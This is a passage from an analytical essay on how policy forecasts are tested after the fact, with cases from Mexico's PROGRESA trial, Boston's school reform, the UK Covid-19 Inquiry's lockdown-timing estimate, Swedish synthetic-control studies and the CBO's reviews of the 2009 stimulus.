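| Boys 13–15, behind, finished grade 6 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

Each trial effect is a range because Todd and Wolpin calculated it in three ways: the gap between treatment and control villages in 1998, the change in the treatment villages from 1997 to 1998, and that change minus the change in the control villages. Each predicted effect is also a range because the researchers applied the model to three groups of unsubsidized families. For each group, they subtracted actual attendance from the attendance the model predicted with the subsidy.

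### Accurate attendance, inaccurate effects

The model predicted attendance to within about one point in the first four rows, and Todd and Wolpin conclude that it forecast the programme's effect accurately, though better for girls than for boys. It predicted effects less accurately than attendance. For boys aged 12 to 15, its attendance forecast was off by only 0.8 points, but its predicted effect was roughly twice the effect measured in the trial.

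The model could predict attendance with the subsidy almost correctly and still overstate the subsidy's effect because two errors cancelled. When Todd and Wolpin removed the subsidy inside the model, predicted attendance among boys in the treatment villages fell by 12.1 points, to about 65%. Boys in the control villages, who had no subsidy, attended at a rate of 72.5%. The model therefore put attendance without the subsidy too low and the effect of the subsidy too high, so the sum of the two was nearly right. An accurate forecast of the level under one option is weak evidence that a model has correctly estimated the difference between two options, and an advisor's credit depends on that difference.

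The trial's estimates for these subgroups are imprecise. In 1998, the treatment villages had 262 boys aged 12 to 15 and the control villages had 182. Even if we ignore that children in the same village tend to behave alike, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. The trial's estimate of 3.8 points is compatible with a prediction of 7.7, but the gap from 12.1 is harder to explain by chance. Todd and Wolpin note that when they included families with land, the trial's effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls. The model's error for boys may therefore have been smaller than the gap shown in the table.

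In their 2006 paper, Todd and Wolpin used a much simpler method. For each child in the control villages, they found other control children whose families had the higher income and lower child wage in the budget equation above, and used those children's school enrolment as the forecast. This method requires no assumed form for preferences, but it ignores the option of staying at home. For girls aged 12 to 15, it predicted an increase of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 in the trial. For boys, the prediction of 2.1 was close to the trial result of 2.8, but only because errors for younger and older boys offset each other. The method predicted no increase for boys of 12 and 13, compared with 4.9 in the trial, and an increase of 5.7 for boys of 14 and 15, compared with 1.6.

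The simple method also requires real families with the adjusted income and wage, and about 11% of children had no such match. When Todd and Wolpin raised the subsidy by half, the share without a match rose to nearly 40% of girls and about 60% of boys. The full structural model doesn't need matches because its equations can be used to calculate an effect for any subsidy, but the trial tested only one schedule of payments. The trial's result is good evidence about a slightly larger grant and much weaker evidence about a grant twice as large or a bonus for finishing ninth grade, both of which Todd and Wolpin also simulated.

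### Whether to hold the experiment out

Todd and Wolpin used the trial only to check their model. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago argue in *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010) for using it to estimate the model. An analyst who has data only on unsubsidized families has to assume that a grant of 100 pesos affects schooling as much as a 100-peso fall in the child's wage. That assumption fails if extra money is worth more to a family when the child is at school than when the child is working.

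Attanasio and colleagues fitted a model to boys aged 10 to 16 in both sets of villages and let the grant and the wage have separate effects. A peso of grant affected the value of schooling about four times as much as a peso of wages, and a statistical test firmly rejected the assumption that the effects were equal. Data from the control villages alone could not have revealed this difference, because nobody there received a grant.

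In the trial, the programme raised boys' enrolment by 5 points on average. The model estimated an effect of 4.7 points when fitted to both treatment and control villages, and 3.1 points when fitted only to control villages. The programme also raised children's wages by about 6% in the treatment villages, because fewer children were available for work. Accounting for this wage increase hardly changed the 4.7-point estimate but lowered the 3.1-point estimate, moving it further from the trial result.

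The 3.1 is a real prediction, and it was too low by more than a third of the effect. The 4.7 is a weaker test because the model that produced it had already used the outcomes of the subsidized families, so a large error in their average would have been surprising.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the assumption of equal effects might explain why Todd and Wolpin's model did poorly for boys, but the direction of the errors counts against this. If grants influence families more than wages do, a model that estimates the effect of a grant from wages should predict too small an effect, as the control-only version did. Todd and Wolpin's model predicted too large an effect for boys. They used a different sample, of landless families, which may explain some of the contrast, but the two models relied on the same assumption and nearly the same data, and their errors still went in opposite directions.

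Holding data out makes the final estimates less precise, even when the model predicts the held-out data well. In Bayesian statistics, the probability that a model is right should depend on all the available data, so setting some aside seems wasteful. *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2012) examines a possible justification based on modellers' incentives. Modellers who can see all the data can keep adjusting a model until it fits, and the fit then exaggerates how well the data support the model. They gain less from these adjustments when a policymaker withholds some of the data.

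Todd and Wolpin had the same worry about their own field, where researchers commonly revise a model after seeing how well earlier versions fit. But their holdout was voluntary, and other researchers had published results from the trial by 2000, before Todd and Wolpin's first draft. A modeller who knows roughly what the answer should be can gradually move towards it without looking at the held-out data.

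An analyst can first test the model on held-out trial data, then refit it to all the data before using it to compare new policies. This provides most of the benefit of both a blind test and a fit to the full data, but it is worth doing only if the analyst reports the test result whatever it is. The test has to come first because a model already fitted to the trial data can no longer make a blind prediction of the trial's results.

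Todd and Wolpin, like Attanasio and colleagues, simulated moving money from the primary grades to the later ones at roughly constant cost, because nearly all younger children attended school anyway. Todd and Wolpin's model predicted that the programme's gain in completed schooling would grow by about a quarter. Attanasio and colleagues predicted that the effect on older boys' enrolment would almost double. The two figures measure different outcomes, and their agreement in direction is not independent confirmation, because both teams used PROGRESA data. Todd and Wolpin's model also predicted that cutting the primary grants without raising the others would lose about 30% of the gain in schooling, because families used the money for younger children to keep older ones out of work. By 2010, the Mexican government was piloting versions of the programme without primary grants, which could provide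 a test of these predictions.

### Machine learning on the same trial

Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether general-purpose prediction methods could match Todd and Wolpin's structural model. Chen trained five methods on the families without subsidies and used them to predict attendance in the treatment villages in 1998. Their average errors over eight groups of children ranged from 2.15 to 2.54 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. The samples differed somewhat because Chen kept some families that Todd and Wolpin had excluded.

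Chen concludes that the Lucas critique has only a mild effect here, because the change in policy made predictions little worse. The scores cannot support this, because they measure how well each method predicted attendance, not the effect of the subsidy. Two of the five methods were single decision trees, which sort children by characteristics such as age and predict the most common outcome in each group. Chen reports that neither tree captured the effect of the subsidy. Both would have made the same predictions if the programme had never existed, yet they scored better than the structural model.

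A decision tree that predicts the most common outcome for similar girls distorts attendance rates. If each of 100 similar girls has a 70% chance of attending school, the tree predicts that all 100 will attend. One tree predicted that 80.3% of girls aged 12 to 15 would attend with the subsidy, and 76.2% did. In the control villages, only 67.3% attended that year. The tree left out the subsidy's effect, but its prediction was close because it happened to overestimate ordinary attendance by about the same amount.

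A method can also predict a group's average correctly while making mistakes about individuals. For boys who were behind in school and had finished the sixth grade, two of Chen's methods predicted the actual attendance rate of 58.5%. One correctly predicted attendance for 80% of the boys and the other for 72%.

The structural model did better when Chen simulated families from marriage onwards, a task in which errors accumulate from year to year. Its errors stayed within 10 points, while some of the machine-learning predictions were off by as much as 30. Chen attributes these larger errors mainly to poor predictions of income and pregnancy, which were inputs to the attendance predictions. The comparison used families who had received no subsidy, so it also doesn't show which approach better predicts a response to a new policy.

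### Boston's school reform

In 2013, Boston wanted to send children to schools closer to home and was considering several plans. Since 1988, the city had had three school zones. Families ranked the schools in their own zone, along with any within a mile and a few open to everyone, and an algorithm assigned places. The mayor and the school superintendent delayed their decision so that Parag Pathak and Peng Shi could forecast what families would do under each plan. The city chose a plan that gives each family its own list of schools, based on its address and the schools' test results.

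*Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi, 2014) reports updated forecasts for the chosen plan, published before the plan took effect. This is a stricter test than a holdout because the outcome did not yet exist and so could not influence the researchers' modeling choices, even unconsciously. It also prevents researchers from trying several models and reporting only the one that matched the outcome.

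For a typical applicant to the younger of the two main entry grades, the new plan removed sixteen schools from the list, kept nine and added three. Pathak and Shi used families' past rankings to estimate how much they valued each characteristic of a school. They then simulated how families would rank the schools on their new lists and ran the city's assignment algorithm on the results. They forecast how far children would travel, how likely families in each neighbourhood were to get into a better school, and how many children would get no place.

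They also made forecasts with a simple rule that required no estimation. It assumed that families prefer schools in a higher test-score tier and, within a tier, closer schools. Such a benchmark is useful because a forecast can look accurate when the outcome was simply easy to predict.

The structural models did not consistently predict the real rankings better than the simple rule, which did just as well in one of the two grades. Pathak and Shi traced most of the problem to their forecasts of who would apply, which the models needed as an input. When given the actual applicants, the models predicted families' rankings and the resulting assignments better than the rule did. Refitting the models to rankings made after the reform improved them very little. This is direct evidence for policy invariance in this case, since families seem to have valued the same things before and after their lists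 changed.

Supporters of structural models can count the second result as a success, because the part of the forecast based on economic theory held up. The result would have been less useful to a mayor choosing a plan in 2013. The actual applicants of 2014 were not yet known, so the forecast available to the city contained both errors. Pathak and Shi conclude that accurately predicting a reform's outcome remains an "elusive goal", and recommend repeating each forecast with a range of assumptions about the inputs.

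An error in the predicted number of applicants may distort a comparison between plans less than a forecast for one plan. If more children apply than expected, more will go without a place under every plan, and the best plan may still be the best. But the error would distort the comparison if the extra applicants lived in neighbourhoods that one plan served much better than another.

Boston was also a favourable setting. The researchers had cleaner data about the people affected than most policies offer, including each family's full ranking of schools and exact address. Families had nothing to gain by misreporting their preferences under the city's algorithm, so their rankings were a good guide to what they wanted. The reform mostly changed which schools they could choose.

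### Mergers, trade agreements and other things that changed

Retrospective tests in other fields have had mixed results. Competition authorities use merger simulations to forecast how far prices will rise if two firms combine. Pathak and Shi cite a 2006 study by Craig Peters, which found that such simulations did not accurately predict ticket prices after US airline mergers. To be accurate, a merger simulation needs correct assumptions about how the merged firm will set prices and what will happen to its costs, as well as a correct model of customers' choices. Pathak and Shi also cite a pay scheme that Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair designed for a firm with a structural model in 2011. Its results matched the model's predictions.

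In 2005, the economist Timothy Kehoe reported that three prominent trade models had drastically underestimated the growth in trade between member countries after the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994. The models also missed much of the variation between industries. The second error is stronger evidence against them, because a general boom could have raised trade everywhere without the agreement but would be less likely to change the pattern across industries.

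Later events are hard to use as a test of a model's predictions because they also reflect changes other than the policy. Suppose a model predicts that a tariff will raise the price of taxed goods by 5% and leave other prices alone. Inflation then raises all prices by 10%, so taxed goods go up by about 15% and the rest by 10%. A direct comparison makes the model look wrong by about 10 points for every good, though it was exactly right about the tariff.

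*Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* (Adão, Costinot and Donaldson, 2023) develops a test for trade models that allows for this. It checks whether the gap between observed and predicted changes is related to the policy changes themselves. In the example, the gap is 10 points for both taxed and untaxed goods, so the model passes. If taxed goods had gone up by 18%, their gap would be larger and the model would fail. The test requires the tariffs to be unrelated to other causes of price changes. If a government protects industries already in trouble, this condition does not hold, and the test could reject a good model or pass a bad one.

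### Replacing a trial's control group

Methods that use comparison groups need a different test, because they start from units that received the policy. In a within-study comparison, researchers keep the treated group from a randomized trial, replace its control group with people from outside the trial, and estimate the effect again. Apart from chance, any difference from the trial's result is error from the substitute control group.

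In 1986, Robert LaLonde introduced the design of testing non-experimental estimates against a randomized trial, using a US job training programme. He replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and applied the statistical adjustments economists then used. Many of the resulting estimates were far from the trial's, and an analyst without the trial would have had no reliable way to tell which to trust.

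Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong reviewed later comparisons in 2008 and found more encouraging results, with close agreement with trials in three situations. In the first, a cutoff on a score determined who received the programme, and researchers compared people just above and below it. In the second, the comparison group, usually local, already resembled the treated group before any adjustment. In the third, researchers knew and had measured what led people into the programme. The review supports choosing similar comparison units over relying on statistical adjustment to correct for dissimilar ones, which is also the reason for choosing a donor pool carefully.

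Few within-study comparisons test synthetic control, because the method is mostly used for single countries, states or cities, and governments rarely assign policies to these at random. A suitable test would need a trial that randomized many regions, each with a long record of outcomes, and similar regions outside the trial. Researchers could then use the outside regions to build a synthetic control for each treated region and compare the average estimated effect with the trial's estimate. Without more such tests, the case for synthetic control's accuracy depends mainly on simulations and placebo studies.

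To test estimates for a region that rejected advice, researchers would have to reverse the exercise. They would use regions outside the trial that adopted the measure to predict what outcomes the trial's control regions would have had with it, then compare those predictions with the outcomes in the trial's treated regions.

### Scoring a model by the decisions it leads to

All the tests so far measure errors in predicted outcomes, but a small error that changes a decision can do more harm than a large one that doesn't. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2019) therefore scores each method by the value of the decisions it recommends.

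One example is a programme of payments for school attendance in Morocco. Each method could use data from the whole PROGRESA trial in Mexico and from Moroccan families who had received no payments. The task was to recommend which Moroccan children should be eligible, and the recommendations were checked against a randomized trial in Morocco.

Gechter and colleagues valued a year of school at about $1,000 in extra lifetime earnings. A year of payments for a child of ten or older cost $150, or 0.15 of that value, and the government pays only for children who attend. The programme is worth offering to a group of such children if

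0.85 × attendance with payments ≥ attendance without payments

In Mexico, 96% of ten-year-old boys attended school without payments and 97% attended with them, so the programme would mostly pay families for what they were doing anyway. For this group, 0.85 × 97 is about 82, well below 96. Among 14-year-old boys, attendance rose from 60% to 74%. The payments were just worthwhile for them, since 0.85 × 74 is about 63, slightly above 60.

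To compare two methods, the researchers look only at the children on whom they disagree. The score is the average, over all children, of

(first method's recommendation − second method's recommendation) × (actual effect − cost)

where a recommendation is 1 for paying and 0 for not paying. The result equals the second method's regret minus the first's, because the value of the best possible rule is the same for both and cancels. Nobody needs to know the best rule to calculate it.

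The simplest method assumed that the effect for each age and sex would be the same in Morocco as in Mexico. The table compares the other methods with this one. The values are in school years per child, and 0.01 of a school year is worth about $10.

| Method | Share of children it would pay for | Value relative to the age-and-sex rule (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age-and-sex effects from Mexico | 13% | – |
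| Pay for everyone | 100% | −0.065 (0.010) |
| Random forest trained on the Mexican trial | 38% | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Simple structural model of Moroccan families | 45% | −0.046 (0.009) |
| Dynamic structural model of Moroccan families | 0.1% | −0.004 (0.008) |

The random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, did worse than the age-and-sex rule, although it used many more characteristics of each child. Gechter and colleagues suspect that it fitted peculiarities of the Mexican programme that did not apply elsewhere, which they call "contextual overfitting". The simple structural model overestimated the effects of the payments.

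The dynamic model, which resembles the one that Attanasio and colleagues built for Mexico, led to a policy of paying for almost nobody. The trial could not distinguish the value of that policy from that of the age-and-sex rule. At this price, paying for no one was close to the best choice, so any method that predicted small effects would have scored well. This is a weakness of the approach as a test of models, since a method with poor predictions can score well when the decision is easy. The weakness matters less to a government that has to make that particular decision.

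The score also depends on what the government wants. Paying for everyone raised enrolment by 3.5 points more than the age-and-sex rule did, so a minister who cared only about enrolment would have preferred it. Gechter and colleagues had collected data from seven programmes but report results for only one pair of countries and call them preliminary, so the order of the methods in the table should carry little weight. The scoring method could apply to any advisor, human or machine, whose recommendations cover many cases in which a trial later measures the effects.

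### Tests happen where testing is easy

In these tests, thousands of families make similar choices, the outcome arrives within a year or so, and one family's choice has little effect on another's. A cabinet deciding on a lockdown or sanctions has none of these advantages. It faces one decision, often with no close precedent, and the result depends on how whole populations and other governments react. Pathak and Shi note that opportunities to validate structural models are rare, especially where a model influenced a high-stakes decision.

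The errors measured in Mexico and Boston are more likely to understate than to overstate the errors in strategic advice. In Mexico, the model predicted the behaviour of families drawn at random from the same population as the families it was fitted to. In Boston, the forecast was less accurate because the mix of applicants changed, even though preferences stayed stable. Anyone modelling a national crisis also has to forecast the model's inputs, usually from much less data.

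Trials can also miss effects that appear only at full scale, as in the ferry example. Attanasio and colleagues could detect the rise in children's wages because the PROGRESA trial randomized whole villages. Even that design would miss a change in wages across all of Mexico, because such a change would affect the treatment and control villages alike.

Later events create their own selection problem because they test only policies that somebody adopted. Boston considered several plans, but families ranked schools under only one. The outcome could show how wrong the forecast for that plan was, though any comparison with the rejected plans still depends on the model. When officials choose a plan partly because of its favourable forecast, they are more likely to pick one whose benefits the model overestimates. A disappointing result therefore need not mean that the model overestimated the other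 plans' benefits by as much.

Institutions could learn much more than they do now if, before choosing, they published a forecast for every serious option, along with the forecasts of any inputs. Each decision would then test at least one prediction. Some rejected options would be tested later, when the same government reversed its decision or a similar one adopted the measure.

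## Two official verdicts that rested on a model

Official reviewers who judge a past decision rarely have a randomized trial or published forecasts for every option, so they often use a model. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry did so in November 2025 to estimate how many deaths a late lockdown had caused. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides Congress with economic estimates, did so repeatedly after the stimulus law of 2009. The CBO's estimates could hardly have contradicted the original forecast, while the Inquiry's figure depended much more on what happened.

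### The 23,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to keep their distance from others and to stay at home if someone in their household was ill. On 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The chair's statement instead attributed the figure to what "the evidence suggests", and the *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* used "Modelling shows".

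The model came from Imperial College London. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) used a compartmental model with separate age groups, care homes and stages of hospital treatment. They fitted it to each of England's seven health service regions, using daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results, contact surveys and antibody tests on blood donors. The antibody data were important because few infected people could get a test in spring 2020. They used records of 17,702 hospital patients to estimate how the illness progressed.

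Transmission in the model follows a straight line between the dates of major policy changes and changes direction only on those dates. For the counterfactual, the researchers moved the spring measures a week earlier and reran the model. This assumes that people would have cut their contacts just as sharply a week sooner, when fewer people had died. They also assumed that immunity did not fade during 2020 and that infections did not cross between regions.

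The model produces 48,600 deaths by 1 July with the actual timing of the measures, and 25,600 with the measures a week earlier. The 95% credible interval for the second figure is 15,900 to 38,400, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. If we treat the 48,600 as exact, acting a week earlier could have avoided 10,200 to 32,700 deaths, a cut of 21% to 67%. The interval does not account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

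An earlier version gives some idea of how much such choices matter. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) presented the first results in January, six months before the journal version.

| Estimate | January 2021 | July 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-wave deaths with the actual timing | 36,700 | 48,600 |
| First-wave deaths with measures a week earlier | 15,700 | 25,600 |
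| Deaths avoided | 21,000 (57%) | 23,000 (47%) |
| Effect of halving contact between care homes and the public | 44% fewer care home deaths | No marked effect |

The later version also fitted deaths outside hospitals and care homes, which helps explain its higher totals. The estimate for lockdown timing changed only modestly, but the estimate for care home visits fell almost to zero. An inquiry that relied on the January version could have blamed ministers for thousands of care home deaths that the same team's July version no longer attributed to visits.

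### What a week is worth

A week can matter so much because infections grow exponentially before a lockdown. If they double every d days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/d). If lockdown makes infections fall at the same rate whenever it starts, later infections and deaths are proportional to the number of infections on its first day, so starting a week earlier divides deaths by the same factor.

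| Doubling time in days | Growth in a week | Deaths avoided by starting a week earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2.0 times | 50% |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 62% |
| 4 | 3.4 times | 70% |
| 3.5 | 4.0 times | 75% |
| 3 | 5.0 times | 80% |

The doubling time was hard to measure in March 2020 because testing was expanding along with the epidemic. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) gives the figures. Ferguson led the Imperial team, is an author of the Knock study and sat on SAGE. The UK's cumulative case count rose from 319 to 1,543 in the week to 16 March, which implies doubling every 3.1 days, but some of that rise came from extra tests. New hospital patients rose from 2,836 in one week to 9,117 in the next, which implies doubling every 4.2 days. Ferguson himself estimated about 4 days.

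A doubling time of 4 days implies that acting a week earlier would have cut deaths by 70%, but the published model gives a cut of 47% by 1 July. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in June 2020 that acting a week earlier might have halved the deaths, and later called this estimate deliberately conservative. He gives a cut of 48% by the end of November, and says it is not much larger because a smaller spring epidemic would have left the autumn wave growing slightly faster. That cannot explain why the cut was already only 47% by 1 July. Part of the reason may be that infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began, so the doubling-time calculation does not hold for deaths there. The Inquiry applied Ferguson's November percentage to the July total, which made little difference because the two percentages are nearly the same.

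*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a separate model and estimates that introducing the voluntary and mandatory measures a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June. Acting earlier saves many lives in both models, but this estimate of deaths avoided is about 50% higher than the other.

### Which branch the model computed

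In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, wrote to the Inquiry. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence in the 48% figure. He also noted that the model had simulated a different scenario from the one the Inquiry described. The executive summary referred to a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March, but Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier, so the voluntary measures began around 9 March.

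The Inquiry's mistake was partly excusable. Humpherson acknowledges that the published paper did not make this explicit, and Ferguson's witness statement describes the scenario simply as moving the lockdown from 23 March to 16 March.

The distinction can change the answer greatly. Suppose there are 100 new infections a day on 9 March, and the daily number is doubling every 4 days. The voluntary measures slow the doubling to every 8 days, and the lockdown then makes infections fall.

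| Branch | Daily infections when lockdown starts | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | 617 | – |
| No earlier advice, lockdown on 16 March | 336 | 45% |
| Advice on 9 March, lockdown on 16 March | 183 | 70% |

In this example, moving only the lockdown achieves less than two-thirds of the reduction. If the voluntary measures had stopped growth altogether, doing so would not have lowered the starting level, though it would still have prevented a week of infections. The 23,000 is therefore probably too high an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. Nobody has published a corrected figure from the same model, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

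The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied the same day. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), he accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and noted that the main report was more careful, estimating that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. He said that the confusion over the voluntary measures did not change the Inquiry's position, because the chair had relied on all the written and oral evidence and had used the model to illustrate a broader finding. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion that acting earlier would have saved many lives, but a weaker defence of the number, which the Inquiry took only from this model.

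### The critics and the modellers

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, object to the reasoning as well as the wording. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they called the report thorough but wrote that it "fails to question faulty assumptions" and does not adequately consider other explanations. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, describes a later post in which they argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how the public would have reacted. They added that the model mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary changes, and that scenario models are "what ifs" and not predictions.

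The point about voluntary changes is right, as the regulator's letter confirms. The point about scenarios is less convincing, because planning scenarios explore what might happen under assumed conditions, whereas Knock and colleagues fitted their model to the epidemic after it had happened. Johnston reports that Heneghan and Jefferson also said the modelling had not appeared as a peer-reviewed study in a journal. This is wrong, since *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

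In 2022 the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from daily deaths, using the known distribution of times between infection and death, and concluded that fatal infections in the UK were probably already falling before the lockdown began. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) examines the evidence that full lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection, with new analyses for several European countries. It also criticizes epidemic models for neglecting most differences between individuals. If the people with the most contacts tend to catch a virus first, growth can slow sooner than in a model that treats everyone of the same age as alike.

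Knock and colleagues, by contrast, found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below 1 in England. But their model allowed the trend in transmission to change only at policy dates, so it tends to attribute gradual changes in behaviour to the nearest measure. Wood's method avoids that restriction but depends on accurate estimates of the time from infection to death, because a shift of a few days determines whether the estimated peak falls before or after 23 March.

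Even if Wood is right, delay did harm, because infections were growing fast until the middle of March and the same voluntary measures a week earlier would have stopped that growth at a lower level. But in that case, an advisor who called for firm voluntary measures on 9 March would deserve more credit than one who wanted a legal lockdown on 16 March.

Ferguson concedes that we will never know whether a more voluntary approach could have worked in Britain. He argues that it would have had to reduce contacts by a similar amount, and that governments that act earlier can use somewhat weaker measures for the same number of deaths. He also argues that acting early costs the economy no more, because governments can lift the measures sooner. The separate timing model supports this, since its earlier lockdown lasts 35 days instead of 69.

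The 23,000 figure also can't show whether advisors gave poor advice. It measures the harm from acting late, but a late decision can follow from sensible advice based on bad data. Ferguson calculates that the surveillance data available on 11 March missed more than 90% of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than those data indicated. To judge the advice, the Inquiry also had to establish who knew what and when, which it did from documents and witnesses because the model could not provide that information.

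### Sweden without a lockdown

Sweden seems to offer a check on the model, because it relied mostly on advice while its neighbours locked down. *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (Herby, 2026) reviews five studies that built a synthetic Sweden from countries with lockdowns. They include the studies by Born and colleagues and by Latour and colleagues described earlier; *The unseen toll*; and studies by Sang-Wook Cho (2020) and by Martin Conyon and Steen Thomsen (2021).

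| Study | Data before the lockdown | Largest donors | Estimated effect of a lockdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born and colleagues, matching infections | 13 days | Denmark, Netherlands, Finland | 75% fewer infections, 48% fewer deaths |
| Born and colleagues, matching deaths | 13 days | Belgium, Portugal, Finland | 27% fewer infections, 38% fewer deaths |
| Cho | 25 days | Finland, Greece, Norway | About 75% fewer infections |
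| Conyon and Thomsen | 24 days | Finland, Denmark, Greece | 62% to 67% fewer deaths |
| Latour and colleagues | 15 days | Different for each outcome | 61% fewer infections, 40% fewer deaths |
| *The unseen toll* | 20 weeks | Norway, Denmark, Lithuania | About 3,400 fewer excess deaths |

All of these estimates suggest that a lockdown would have helped, but their sizes depend heavily on which countries Sweden is compared with. Born and colleagues report reductions of 75% in infections and 38% in deaths, using a different synthetic Sweden for each figure, one mostly Nordic and Dutch and the other more than half Belgian. When they matched on infections and removed one donor country at a time, the estimated cut in deaths ranged from 26% without the Netherlands to 82% without Finland. Their conclusion also changed as data accumulated. An early version of the study, summarized in Di Casola's *Do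 lockdowns work?*, found that a lockdown would not have helped much. In the final version, the effects took three to four weeks to appear, so the early data had probably ended too soon to show them.

In Born and colleagues' placebo tests, Sweden had by far the largest ratio of later to earlier error. They did not calculate a p-value, but ranking first among 14 countries gives 1/14, or 0.07. For *The unseen toll*, Herby counts at least four of 29 donors with placebo effects as large as Sweden's by the end of the study period, which gives a p-value of about 0.17.

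Herby argues that early infections, rather than policy, produced the effect that the method estimated. Skiers brought the virus home from the Alps in late February, and the regions hit hardest were those whose school holiday fell in week 9 of the year, including Stockholm. He divided Sweden by holiday week into four imaginary countries, all with the same policy, and built a synthetic control for each. The estimated effect of a lockdown was large only for the week 9 regions, and small or negative for the rest by the end of the summer.

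This is good evidence that the number of infections before the lockdown strongly influences the estimates, but Herby goes too far in expecting similar effects in all four regions. A lockdown that halves deaths prevents 500 deaths per million where 1,000 per million would have died, but only 50 where 100 would have. An effective lockdown would therefore prevent many deaths per million in Stockholm and few elsewhere. Herby accepts that his test does not rule out a benefit in the Stockholm regions.

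Herby (2024), in *Don't Jump to Faulty Conclusions*, replaced the short record with weekly mortality from a much longer period and found no significant effect of the missing lockdown. His null result has the same weakness as the estimates he criticizes, because death rates in 2017 contain no information about how many infected skiers would return in 2020. Imported infection is what Spruk calls a silent factor, one that can't be seen in the data before the epidemic but is decisive once it starts.

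Voluntary behaviour complicates the Swedish comparison as well as the English model. Using mobile phone location data, Born and colleagues found that Swedes began travelling less and staying at home more before the lockdown date, though the change was smaller than in the synthetic control. The Swedish studies therefore estimate the effect of adding compulsion to advice and voluntary caution, while the English model estimates the effect of introducing the whole package a week earlier. Early action could have had a large effect in England even if compulsion would have had a small one in Sweden.

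Swedes may also have been more careful because the rest of Europe had locked down, a possibility that Born and colleagues cannot rule out. If so, people might have been less careful than Swedes were if no European country had locked down, and the Swedish record would overstate how well the voluntary approach would have worked across Europe.

### Judging the stimulus with the forecast's own numbers

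In February 2009, the US Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a package of spending and tax cuts with an estimated cost of $787 billion. The law required recipients to report how many jobs the money paid for, and required the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to comment on their reports. By that autumn, recipients had reported about 640,000 jobs. In its first review, in November 2009, the CBO explained that this count was a poor measure of the law's effect. Some of the jobs would have existed anyway, and the count missed jobs created when workers spent their wages or households spent their tax cuts.

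The CBO therefore made its own estimate. It divided the money into categories and applied a multiplier to each. A multiplier is the amount by which a dollar of spending raises total output. The CBO took its multipliers from economic models and studies of earlier policies, and those for federal purchases ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. In February 2010, it estimated that the law had raised output by 1.5% to 3.5% in the last quarter of 2009 and employment by 1.0 to 2.1 million people. These ranges were close to its forecast from a year before.

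The review's estimates were bound to be close to the forecast, because the CBO used much the same method for both. If the government spends $100 billion and the multiplier is 1.5, the estimated effect on output is $150 billion. If output then falls by $200 billion, the review implies that it would have fallen by $350 billion without the stimulus. If output rises by $100 billion, the review implies that it would have fallen by $50 billion. The estimated effect is $150 billion in both cases because it doesn't depend on the observed outcome.

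The CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, acknowledged this at a meeting of business economists in March 2010. He said that the office had essentially repeated its earlier exercise and had not made an independent check. Asked whether the reviews would have shown it if the stimulus had failed to work as forecast, he agreed that they would not have.

Elmendorf's admission means that the reviews could not have shown whether the stimulus worked. It became a standard argument against the stimulus, but it is not evidence that the stimulus failed. An advisor who had correctly opposed the law because the multiplier was near zero would have lost the argument in every review, whatever happened to the economy, because the CBO had already assumed a larger multiplier. Learned simulators can create the same circularity when one model both recommends an action and scores it.

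The CBO's practice has a good defence, which the CBO explained in its reports. Data on output and employment after the law added little information about its effect, because nobody could observe the economy without it. In the best-known forecast of the period, from January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists on the incoming administration's team, projected that unemployment would peak at about 8% with a stimulus and 9% without one. It reached 10% that October. The unemployment rate alone is compatible both with the critics' conclusion that the stimulus had not worked and with the defenders' reply that the recession had been worse than anyone knew in January.

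Given that problem, multipliers from earlier research may have been the best available guide, and discarding them after one bad year would have been a mistake. The reviews also contained some new information, since they used actual rather than projected spending. The CBO changed its multipliers when the research changed, and in November 2011 it lowered the bottom of its range for federal purchases from 1.0 to 0.5. The reviews gave Congress useful updated estimates but had almost no value as a test of the CBO's original advice.

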